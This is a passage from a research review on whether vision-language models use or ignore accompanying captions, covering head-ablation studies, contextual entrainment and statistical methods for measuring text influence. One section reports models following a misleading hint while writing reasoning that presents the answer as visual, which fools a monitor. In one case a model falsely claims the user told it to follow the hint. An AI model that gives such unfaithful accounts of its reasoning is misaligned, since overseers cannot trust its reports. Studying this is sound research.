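| Caption | Pascal VOC | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
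| Caption | CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| Caption | CIFAR-100 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Caption | ImageNet100 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 68.0 | 95.2 |
| Caption | CUB-Color | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

The promotion heads had the expected effect on every collection. The evidence for the router head is weaker. It helped with all the image questions, though less than the image promotion head did, and clearly helped with caption questions on only two collections. The CIFAR collections left almost no room for improvement, and accuracy fell by 5 points on CUB-Color. Hua and colleagues attribute that drop to the model's difficulty with bird colours in images, but it occurred on questions about the caption, which the model can answer without using the image.

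No single head explains Qwen2.5-VL's failures on the CIFAR images, since the model still got more than half of the images wrong when any one of these heads was strengthened. The three heads are also not typical, because the researchers chose them for how much strengthening them improved accuracy. The researchers warn that many other heads gave noisy results that could fit more than one type.

### Describing objects that aren't there

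A false claim can also be part of the request. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. In one example, a model shown a picture of three waterlilies was asked to "Describe the four waterlilies in the image". To rule out simple miscounting, the study kept only pictures for which the model gave the right number when asked how many objects there were. The model was then asked to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained.

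With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the false one in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number up to 80% to 90% of the time and almost never corrected it. The size of the error hardly mattered in these cases, and models would readily describe 59 cats in a picture of nine. LLaVA-OneVision was somewhat better than the others at rejecting such extreme numbers.

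The models' confidence in their counts may explain part of this. When asked for a plain count, they gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects. For five or more, that probability fell and the probabilities of neighbouring numbers rose. The correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Even the highest correlation would account for only about a fifth of the variation.

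The researchers then removed heads one at a time by replacing each head's output at every position with that head's average output over all positions. This deletes the head's information about particular words but keeps its output at the usual size. They ranked the heads by how often removal changed the answer from the false number to the true one, then removed the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives percentages, apparently for all the pictures, including those the models miscounted.

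| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false number, all heads present | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Repeats it, random heads removed | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Repeats it, selected heads removed | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| Gives the true number, all heads present | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| Gives it, random heads removed | 48.5 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| Gives it, selected heads removed | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

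With the selected heads removed, LLaVA-OneVision gave the true number about as often as it normally does when simply asked to count. The models could therefore still count the objects, and the heads had been helping the prompt's number override that count. Removing them changed scores on two general tests by less than 2 points.

The same heads also affected how the models described colour. When the prompt named the wrong colour, for example by asking for a description of a purple banana when the picture showed a yellow one, removing these heads cut the share of descriptions with the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. After the removal, 10% to 16% of descriptions mentioned no colour, so not all of the drop came from corrected colours.

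LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders and connect them to the language model in different ways, but both use the language model Qwen2. Five of their ten most influential heads are the same, including the top two in the same order. Qwen2 has 784 heads at this size, so two random sets of ten would usually have none in common. If each model had separately developed the copying behaviour while learning to handle images, it would be unlikely to depend on the same heads. These heads probably copied text in a similar way before either model received images.

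This is only one pair of models, though, and visual training could have adapted the same heads to a new purpose in both. A more direct test would be to remove those heads from the original Qwen2 and use a written description in place of the picture.

### Repeating a word without accepting a claim

Text-only models also reuse words from the prompt, even irrelevant ones. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment, where a model becomes more likely to output any word or word piece that has already appeared in the context. For example, the probability of completing "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Asia" rises after the sentence "Japan is in Asia", and the probability of completing it with "Promotion" rises after the single random word "Promotion".

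Entrainment differs from accepting what a text says, because it occurs even with the random word "Promotion", which makes no claim. It also differs from a simpler kind of copying, in which a model that has seen "A B" completes a second "A" with "B", because entrainment doesn't need a repeated cue. It is also not a conflict with prior knowledge, since the sentence about Japan is true and the question is about Greece.

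A statement's meaning still affects how much it raises the likelihood that a model will repeat its words. In the five models that Niu and colleagues tested, false statements had a larger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the likelihood of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the likelihood of "Asia".

Entrainment often leaves the answer unchanged. It typically multiplied a word's probability by 10 to 100, but that probability started between 0.00001 and 0.001. In questions about capital cities, an irrelevant capital in the context rose from an average rank of 1,757 among possible next words to about 38, while the right answer stayed first. Entrainment should matter more when the right answer has only a small lead.

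For the bench photograph, entrainment means that a caption containing "red" could make the model more likely to write "red", even if the caption doesn't say the umbrella is red. "Joan's red car is parked outside" might have this effect, and so might "Joan's umbrella is not red". A model that wrote "red umbrella" after either caption would have used the text without following its meaning. Zhou and colleagues' results with shuffled captions fit this idea, because the shuffled words overturned more correct answers than meaningless filler did.

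It is not known how much of the effect of captions is entrainment. Goyal and Das (2026), in *ENTRAP-VL*, describe the question as largely unexamined in vision-language models and provide 1,500 test items for studying it, but report no results. Some items contain statements that are false only of the picture, such as that a doormat reads "departure" when it reads "welcome". Others contain statements that are false of the world, such as that a doormat makes people lighter. The remaining items contain true but irrelevant statements, which could show how much a model reuses words when there is no conflict.

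Niu and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible for entrainment in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on-off switches for all 1,024 heads at once, with an objective that rewarded suppressing entrainment while switching off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, the search found 36 heads. Switching them off moved the irrelevant capital from rank 38 back to about 1,290 and reduced the model's other abilities only slightly.

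The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each kind of fact, with some overlap between sets. Niu and colleagues conclude that the heads are specific to the kind of fact. But when they tested the model without the capital-city heads on other kinds of fact, they included no distracting context. The test therefore shows that the model still knew those facts, but not whether it was still open to entrainment about them. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that if the sets are separate, reducing entrainment may require a new search for every kind of fact.

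### Early text and late images

The layer at which information becomes available can also affect which source a model uses. Paraselli and colleagues studied this with false statements about famous people, buildings and artworks. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then ask where it is, identifying the tower either by name or by a picture. They tested each model only on subjects it could identify and facts it could recall. For five of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of answers that came from memory rather than from the false statement.

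| Model | Building's country, named | Building's country, pictured | Artist, named | Artist, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |

Three experiments on the smallest model of each family suggest why. The first tested the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process every position separately and help retrieve stored facts. The researchers disabled the MLPs in five layers at a time at the subject's positions. This moved the models strongly towards the false statement when the subject was pictured, but much less when it was named. The models therefore relied more on retrieval from memory for pictured subjects.

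Next, they stopped the subject's positions from attending to the false statement. This shifted the model sharply towards the answer from memory when the subject was named, but had little effect when it was pictured. Restoring the MLPs' normal outputs, with the attention still blocked, largely cancelled the shift. So when the subject is named, attention to the statement seems to work mainly by suppressing retrieval of the usual fact.

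Finally, the researchers took the activations of a pictured subject from a late layer and inserted them into the first layer. The rate of answers from memory fell, approaching the rate for named subjects. This supports their explanation that the model recognises a pictured subject too late to suppress the usual fact.

Gemma 3 27B is an exception, since its MLPs were suppressed whether the subject was named or pictured. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still answered from memory more often when the subject was pictured than when it was named.

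In this experiment, the model relied on memory over the text because it processed the picture slowly. When text and image give competing answers, the same delay could favor the text. In LLaVA-OneVision, most of the highest-ranked heads that repeated the prompt's number were in the first layer, as were half of those in Qwen2-VL, so the number may have begun to affect the answer before the model had finished counting. Hua and colleagues' probes likewise detected a mismatch between image and caption only after both labels had become readable. But no one has tested whether making the image available earlier would stop a model from repeating a false caption.

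### Heads that favour the text and heads that oppose it

The influence of false text does not depend on one small group of heads in every model. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions that wrongly assumed an object was in the image. For each question, they calculated L, the log-odds of the answer that accepts the false assumption over the answer that fits the image. They then replaced one head's activation with its activation from a neutral question about the same image. If L fell, the head had been pushing the model towards the false assumption, and if L rose, the head had been pushing the model away from it.

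Every model had both driving and resisting heads. The total effect of the driving heads was on average 1.51 times that of the resisting heads, but it was spread across more heads. The top five heads of each kind accounted for 14% of the driving effect and 27% of the resisting effect. Removing driving heads made the models accept fewer false assumptions, removing resisting heads made them accept more, and removing random heads changed little.

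Removing the selected driving heads often had only a partial effect. LLaVA-7B still accepted 66% of the false assumptions, down from 86%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 23%, down from 29%. Either many weaker heads also contribute, or other parts of the network do. The driving heads were mainly in middle and late layers, unlike many of the heads that repeated a false number. This difference may come from the models and tasks, or from how each study scored the heads.

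Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, controlled the choice more fully. In four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, they ran each conflicting image-text pair, as well as an image-only and a text-only version. They looked for attention heads that moved the answer towards the image when given their activation from the image-only run, and towards the text when given their activation from the text-only run. Using 10 examples, they selected 30 of more than 1,000 heads and called them arbitration heads.

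They favoured the image by adding an amount b to the attention scores of image tokens in these heads and subtracting b from those of text tokens. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the ratio of image weight to text weight by e²ᵇ. They set b close to 30 for the highest-ranked head and lower for the others. At 30, the ratio grows by a factor of about 10²⁶, so the head effectively stops receiving the text.

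| Change to Qwen3-VL-8B | Image's answer when favouring the image | Text's answer when favouring the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| Written instruction | 61.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 random heads | 47.5 | 44.6 |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| 30 arbitration heads | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| All heads | 77.1 | 86.7 |

The figures are percentages on one set of conflict pairs. Changing the heads also worked on three other sets, so the effect is not specific to the 10 examples. Pan and colleagues take the last row as confirmation that selecting the right heads matters, because changing all of them brought no further gain. The random controls support this, but the last row also shows that cutting off one source everywhere can produce almost the same result, so the result does not require heads that compare the two sources.

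The search could not distinguish heads that determine whether the answer follows the image or the text from heads that pass on whatever answer they receive. Heads that only pass on an answer would also move the output towards the image in one test and towards the text in the other, which is the effect the researchers looked for. The 30 heads are clearly important routes from the inputs to the answer, but they may not determine which input it follows.

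### From a changed output to a mechanism

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that removing heads gives the best available evidence of what causes a model's behaviour. A map of where a head attends is weaker evidence. For example, the top head for repeating false numbers attended mostly to nearby text in LLaVA-OneVision and mostly to the image in Janus-Pro, and neither pattern would have revealed the head's effect. But if removing a head changes the output, that head might carry the caption's words, respond to the request, or support some general process that the answer needs.

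*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how easily causal claims based on removing attention heads can go wrong, using GPT-2 small, an old text-only model with 144 heads. One natural way to code the removal of a head fails because the code acts after the model has mixed the outputs of all the heads. None of the five heads that seemed most important with this code were among the five found by the correct method.

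Even the correct method left the heads' role unclear. Removing the top five hurt a word-copying task far more than removing random heads did. But it was uncertain whether they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, and the evidence for a difference weakened when Huang repeated the test with more examples. Random controls can show that particular heads matter, but a comparison with other tasks is needed to identify their role. The study of false numbers and the work by Niu and colleagues both included such comparisons, which makes their claims more credible.

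Removing a head or multiplying its output by 10 also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. In Qwen2-VL, removing three heads corrected 67% of the false numbers, but removing ten corrected only 3%, probably because the larger change disrupted the model in other ways. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that removing selected heads in medical vision-language models made later layers attend less to the false text, so some of the improvement may come from heads that the researchers did not change.

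Most of the experiments on attention heads that used images tested models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently. Niu and colleagues saw no clear effect of size, but their largest model had only 13 billion parameters. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared 26 text-only models and found that the tendency to repeat whole sentences from the prompt gradually weakened as models grew.

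The tasks were also simpler than describing a captioned photograph. Most had one short right answer, and even the study of false numbers, which let models write up to 75 tokens, scored only the first number they gave. Removing the heads that carry the caption might eliminate the women's names from a description of the bench photograph along with the wrong "red", and a test that scored only the colour would count this as a success. Models without their number-copying heads still repeated a sentence from the prompt at least 96% of the time when asked to, but a model describing a photograph has to pick out the names without being told to copy them.

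## What behaviour can show about ignored text

Outside researchers cannot remove attention heads from the leading proprietary models or read their activations, so they have to judge from the outputs whether a model used a caption. If the text changes even one output, the model did not ignore it, but no single output can show that a model ignored the text.

### Descriptions without caption content

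Suppose a model receives the bench photograph with its caption and writes, "Three women sit on a bench. The one in the middle holds a green umbrella." This output omits the caption's names, the library and the colour red. The model may have ignored the caption, but several other explanations also fit.

If the caption had also called the umbrella green, a model that copied the colour from the caption and a model that never processed the caption would have written the same words. So when the text and image agree on a detail, we can't tell from the output which one the model took it from.

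The model given the false caption may have considered "red" and rejected it. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models restated distracting text in their reasoning and kept returning to it, so each extra piece of text made the reasoning longer. The final answer may contain none of the text, even though the model spent many of its reasoning steps on it.

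The caption may also have changed the emphasis, length or order of the description. Without it, the model might have started with the umbrella or described the women's clothes. Even if the wording would have been the same, the caption may have made the model less confident in a word such as "green". Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found that misleading captions substantially lowered models' confidence as well as their robustness.

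Finally, the caption may matter only for photographs unlike those in the test. For example, a test that uses only clear photographs could find no copying in a model that often copies the caption when the image is poor.

### Outputs that match the caption

A detail that matches the caption does not prove that the model used the caption. If the model writes "red umbrella", it may have misread the photograph, or it may tend to describe umbrellas as red. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities* (2026) reports that models reasoning step by step invented visual details even when they had no image, so a matching detail can come from neither the caption nor the photograph. The women's names are better evidence that the model used the caption, because it has no other way to know that one of them is Joan Pell.

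For details that could have another origin, the test needs runs without the text. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, sampled ten answers to each question with a misleading hint and ten without it. They calculated the total effect

TE = Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | X = 0)

where X is 1 if the hint is present and Y is 1 if the model gives the answer the hint suggests. If a model writes "red" in 70% of descriptions with the caption and 20% without it, the total effect is 0.5. The caption then accounts for "red" in at least half of the descriptions. It remains unclear which of the "red" descriptions would have said "red" anyway, so even a large total effect does not reveal the origin of the word in any one of them.

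### A test with several kinds of text

A better test would start with the photograph and the request alone, repeated perhaps 50 times. These descriptions will differ from one another, and the differences show how much variation to expect without a caption. The researchers would record which details appear, in what order and at what length. They would then repeat the runs with texts of equal length, such as these:

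| Text | Example for the bench photograph | Nearest ENTRAP-VL condition |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The middle woman holds a green umbrella. | True statement about the scene |
| Contradictory | The middle woman holds a red umbrella. | False of this scene but possible elsewhere |
| Irrelevant | The longest African river is the Nile. | True statement about something unrelated |
| Swapped | The older man feeds a brown horse. | None |

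The matching text can reveal changes in emphasis, because it contains no false claim for the model to repeat. The contradictory text tests for copying, and a second version with "yellow" would show whether the colour in the description changes with the text. The irrelevant text measures the effect of having any text at all, which can be considerable. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, meaningless filler had almost half the effect of the captions.

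Each photograph's real caption appears once with that photograph and once with another in the test, so researchers can compare the effects of the same words with each image. If a model sees a photograph of a bench with a caption about a horse and uses the word "horse" in its description, the word probably didn't come from the photograph.

ENTRAP-VL, the test set by Goyal, Das and colleagues, could supply much of the material, although its paper reports no model results. Its text section has 800 images, each with a question, an answer and eight kinds of accompanying text. Each image has three examples of each kind, so researchers can check whether a model responds consistently to the same kind of text. This makes 19,200 combinations in total. Three of the kinds are in the table. The other five are true statements about things associated with the scene, impossible statements about the scene,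 impossible statements about unrelated things, single words associated with the scene, and single words unrelated to it.

The single words are useful because they are never the right answer. For a picture of a white bed, "lamps" is an associated word and "masks" is an unrelated one. If the model answers with either, the match with the supplied word can't be explained by the model answering correctly. Comparing "lamps" with a full sentence about lamps would also show whether a statement influences the model more than the word alone.

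Some of the true statements can help distinguish a model that repeats a word from the text from one that believes a false claim. One is that two pillows on the bed are blue, while the question asks for the colour of the bed. If a model answered "blue" only when given this statement, it would have reused the word without accepting any false claim.

The contradictory statements vary more. For a question about what a dog is doing, one says that the dog's fur is black, which is false but doesn't suggest a wrong answer. Such text did little harm in Le and colleagues' tests, so a model could look resistant to the contradictory statements partly because many of them don't suggest a wrong answer. The questions have short answers and the example statements differ in length, so researchers studying descriptions would have to adapt both.

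People judging the descriptions should not know which text the model received. One judge could list the claims in each description while looking only at the photograph. A second judge could compare these claims with a shuffled list of statements from all the texts in the test, including those the model was not given. Matches with those texts would show how often a description agrees with a caption by chance.

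An example from Hua and colleagues shows why it matters to check each claim in an answer separately. The photograph showed an elderly woman in blue in front of a pile of black bags, and the unrelated caption described girls in uniform holding lacrosse sticks. Asked about the image, InstructBLIP answered, "a girl in a blue uniform is holding a banana". The judging model was given a set of captions for the photograph and the unrelated caption. It had to choose whether the answer was closer to the image, the text or neither, and it chose the image. But "girl" and "uniform" appear in the unrelated caption, so a judge who checked each claim would probably have found signs of both sources.

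### What zero borrowed details can establish

Suppose that 100 descriptions written with the false caption contain no claim derived from it. If the true rate of such descriptions is p, the chance of finding none in 100 independent ones is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A true rate of about 3% is therefore still possible at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of observations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that such a result doesn't show that the treatment never causes it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also covers other confidence levels.

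| Descriptions, none with a borrowed claim | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Highest rate at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The researchers would need about 300 descriptions to lower the limit to 1% at 95% confidence, and these would have to be independent examples of whatever the claim is about. Three hundred descriptions of the bench photograph with one caption would limit the rate for that photograph and caption, but would be weak evidence about others. If the model described each of 10 photographs 10 times, and either always or never copied the caption for a given photograph, the 100 descriptions would contain no more information than 10. The limit would then be 26%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent descriptions would give.

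The calculation also assumes that the judge finds every borrowed claim. If the judge finds only half of them, the true rate could be as high as about 6% even when it finds none in 100 descriptions. This is a practical concern because GPT-4o missed most of the invented content in Oamen and colleagues' chart descriptions.

The limit applies only to claims borrowed from the caption. A caption could still shorten all 300 descriptions without adding a claim to any of them.

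### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Detecting a change in emphasis requires comparing descriptions written with and without the text. Suppose a model mentions the umbrella in 40 of 50 descriptions with the caption and in 35 of 50 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −7 to +27. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a 25-point increase, which would be a substantial effect, so the result does not show that the model ignores the caption.

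*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls it a fundamental misinterpretation to report a non-significant result as "no effect". Such a result may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small or the data too variable to detect one. Small, noisy experiments produce non-significant results most easily, so treating these results as proof that a model ignores the text would reward researchers for collecting less data.

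An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a common version called two one-sided tests. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, ideally before collecting the data. They then test whether they can reject both an increase and a decrease of at least that size. With the usual 5% threshold, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

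If a change of 5 points would matter, the umbrella data fail this test, because their 90% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. A larger experiment could pass, but it would need more than 400 descriptions in each group even if the model mentioned the umbrella exactly 75% of the time in both. Passing would show equivalence only for mentions of the umbrella, because length, order and the other details would each need their own limits.

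### How three measures can disagree

The measures used in studies so far reduce many answers to one number, and they can rank the same models differently. In a hypothetical test, three models each receive 100 photographs of umbrellas with captions that give the wrong colour. Each model is told to describe every umbrella twice, once using the caption and once ignoring it. The table shows how many photographs produced each combination of answers.

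| Told to use the caption | Told to ignore the caption | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption's colour | Photograph's colour | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Caption's colour | Caption's colour | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Photograph's colour | Photograph's colour | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Caption's colour | No colour | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Deng and colleagues calculated the text preference ratio from questions that named neither source, but it can also be calculated from answers given under the instruction to ignore the caption. Selectivity and paired accuracy use both instructions.

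| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text preference ratio | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Paired accuracy | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Answers that name either colour | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Models A and B have the best text preference ratio, B has the best selectivity, and C has the best paired accuracy. Model A always gives the colour in the photograph, so someone who wants descriptions free of false captions might reasonably choose it. But it also gives that colour when told to use the caption, so it scores zero on selectivity and paired accuracy. Model C usually follows instructions to use or ignore the caption, but it repeats the caption's false colour a quarter of the time when told to ignore it.

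When told to ignore the caption, Model B gives no colour for 80 photographs. It scores well because the text preference ratio and selectivity both leave these answers out. Reporting the share of valid answers separately from selectivity, as Hua and colleagues do, would reveal this problem. Oamen and colleagues' resistance score for chart descriptions has the same problem, since it excludes points that a description omits.

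To judge whether Model B ignored the caption in those 80 cases, we need to compare them with its answers under other conditions. Suppose it names the colour for 95 of the photographs when there is no caption. Then at least 75 of the omissions result from adding the caption and the instruction. To separate the effects of the caption and the instruction, the researchers could keep the instruction and change the caption to give the right colour. If the model then wrote "green" again, the conflict between the caption and the photograph had caused the omissions, so the model had used the caption even though it never repeated it.

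Paired accuracy also has two versions, which treat silence differently. The stricter version scores the written answers and gives Model B only 20%. The version that Li and colleagues mainly used compares probabilities, and would give Model B 100% if the photograph's colour were the more probable of the two in all 80 silent cases. Comparing probabilities is better for finding out which colour the model gives the higher probability, while scoring written answers is better for finding out what a reader would get.

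### Whether the changes follow the content

If adding text changes a model's output, the text had an effect, but the model may not have taken any information from it. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) distinguished having an effect from supplying information by checking the direction of the changes. They reversed the usual roles, putting the answer in the text and adding an irrelevant image.

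Thirteen vision-language models were given 200 sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" that can be figurative or literal. They labelled how the phrase was used on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. Each sentence appeared without an image, with an image of the phrase's meaning in that sentence, and with an image of the opposite meaning. The main prompt included an instruction to ignore the image, so no image should have changed any label.

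Adding an image of the right sense changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one of the wrong sense changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. Someone who tested only the misleading images would probably have attributed the changes to their content, although the accurate images changed labels about as often.

The direction test uses the 1,776 cases, out of 10,400, in which the two images led to different labels. Most of these labels should have moved towards the sense shown if the models had taken information from the images, and about half should have moved each way if the images had merely disturbed the models. Only 37% moved towards the sense shown in the misleading image. Omar and colleagues conclude that the labels changed because an image was present, not because of what it depicted.

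The result is strong evidence against a general pull towards the picture. It is weaker evidence that its content had no effect, because 37% is not an even split. If the tendency to move away from the depicted sense is real, content did matter, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. It is hard to tell how much of this tendency is chance, because the 1,776 cases come from the same 200 sentences under different prompts and models. Of the 26 confidence intervals for the average shift between the two images, calculated for each model and type of sentence, 23 included zero.

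The images changed which labels the models got right, but accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. The models agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 54.4% of the labels without an image, 53.7% with an accurate image and 54.7% with a misleading one. A caption could have the same effect, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that a model ignored the caption.

Omar and colleagues were more cautious about their human annotators. In one group of three people, a standard measure of agreement fell from 0.62 with accurate images to 0.52 with misleading ones. In the other group, it stayed at 0.65. Neither comparison was statistically significant, but with 50 sentences of each kind, the study could detect only differences of about 0.20 or more. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about whether the images affected the annotators.

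The direction test would work for captions if the answer could move in two directions. For example, one caption might say that there are two women on the bench and another that there are four. Suppose adding a caption changed the number given in 40 descriptions. If 36 of those changes were in the caption's direction, the model would have taken information from the caption. A split of 20 and 20 would suggest that the caption only disturbed the answer. But with only 40 changes, the true share following the caption could still be anywhere from about 34% to 66%, so ruling out a moderate tendency to follow the caption would take many more examples.

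### Forbidden concepts inside text models

Researchers with access to a model's activations can test whether text that the output doesn't mention is still readable in them. Ramnauth and Scassellati did this with text-only models in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They used 17 kinds of concept, including knives and passwords.

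The model named the concept in 48.3% of its outputs when asked to include it, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when told not to mention it. A model that ignored the prohibition would have named the concept about 10% of the time. The drop to zero was therefore an effect of the text, even though a model that never names the concept might seem to be ignoring the text.

Probes could still detect the forbidden concepts in the activations. At the positions of the words naming the concept, the average probe score in the fourth layer was 0.88 under the prohibition, 0.87 when the model was asked to include the concept and 0.07 when the prompt did not mention it. The high score under the prohibition is expected, because the prompt contains the phrase "white bear" at those positions. The last position of the prompt is more informative. The third-layer score there was 0.67 under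 the prohibition and 0.39 without it, and the difference shrank in deeper layers. Scores were also raised when the prompt described the bear without naming it, although such a description still identifies the concept.

The outputs also moved slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. Their similarity to it averaged 0.012 higher than that of outputs from prompts that did not mention it (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021). When forbidden to mention self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. A search for the forbidden words would have missed this small average effect.

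The experiment does not show that the readable concepts caused the change in meaning. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and call for experiments that alter the activations. Similarly, finding the caption's "red" in a vision-language model with a probe does not show that it affected the model's description. To show that, researchers would have to remove or replace that information and find that the description changes.

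### Reasoning that looks visual

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether this reasoning reveals if a model used the text, with geometry problems whose full question appeared in the image. The added text contained only a hint at a wrong answer, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." They kept only problems that a model got right more than half the time without a hint, so an inability to solve the problems could not by itself explain a shift towards the hinted answer.

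The tests covered two ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models and two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason at length. Every kind of hint except one, an indirect hint written as a line of code, consistently moved the models towards the wrong answer.

The researchers then gave the written reasoning to a monitor model. In one version, they told the monitor that there might have been a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, they didn't mention hints and asked whether the answer relied mainly on the image or on text.

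The ordinary models seldom mentioned the hint, but their short reasoning was often visibly inconsistent with their answers. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B cited the angles and parallel lines in the diagram and calculated 55 degrees, which was not an option. It then chose 90 degrees, the answer in the hint. The monitor that looked for hints classified the hint as ignored because the reasoning never mentioned it. The other monitor detected that the answer did not follow from the diagram.

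The models trained to reason showed the opposite pattern. They mentioned the hint more often, so a monitor that knew what to look for could find it. But they also wrote long, coherent accounts of the diagram, and a monitor that didn't know what to look for often mistook reliance on the hint for visual reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out the right length from the diagram and confirmed it by a second method. It then chose the professor's answer, explaining that the user had instructed it to follow the professor, although the hint contained no such instruction.

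A different monitor, InternVL3-38B, did worse at judging whether answers relied on the image. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor in a smaller check, so a more capable monitor may not solve the problem. The less successful version of the test is the more realistic one, because in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which misleading sentence to look for.

Another reason for caution is how early models often reach their answers. In a separate experiment, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured the probability of each answer after every step of reasoning. The final answer was often already the most probable before the first step or within the first few, and later steps mostly made it more probable. A long description of the diagram may therefore justify an answer the model had already reached some other way.

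Mentioning the text isn't proof of good reasoning either. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) found that models could acknowledge a cue inserted by the researchers and still give an explanation that was not properly grounded. If a model writes that the caption says "red" but the umbrella looks green, the caption has clearly entered its reasoning. Tests that change the photograph or the caption are still needed to show whether its final answer came from the photograph.

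### Claims that each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Supports | Does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| One description without caption content | The description repeats nothing from the caption | The model ignored the caption |
| Outputs change beyond ordinary variation when only the text changes | The text affected the outputs | The origin of a detail in one output |
| Changes mostly follow the text's content | The model took information or words from the text | The model believed the text |
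| No borrowed claims in 300 independent descriptions | The rate is probably below 1% for similar images and texts | The text had no other effects |
| An equivalence test within chosen limits | The text's effect on that feature is small | Other features or texts have no effect |
| A probe finds the caption's content | The model processed that content | The content affected the output |
| Altering that content inside the model changes the output | The content can affect the output | It does so for other images or requests |
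| The reasoning mentions the text | The text entered the written reasoning | The text decided the answer |

Outputs alone can realistically support only claims about particular texts and effects. Researchers might report, for example, that false colours in captions appeared in fewer than 1% of a model's descriptions, and that the captions changed the average length by less than 5%. This would be useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the descriptions, but it would be consistent both with a model that ignored the captions and with one that checked each colour against the photograph and rejected it. Adding true names to the same captions could help distinguish the two, since a model that wrote the names but not the false colours must have used the captions. If the names were missing too, both explanations would remain possible.
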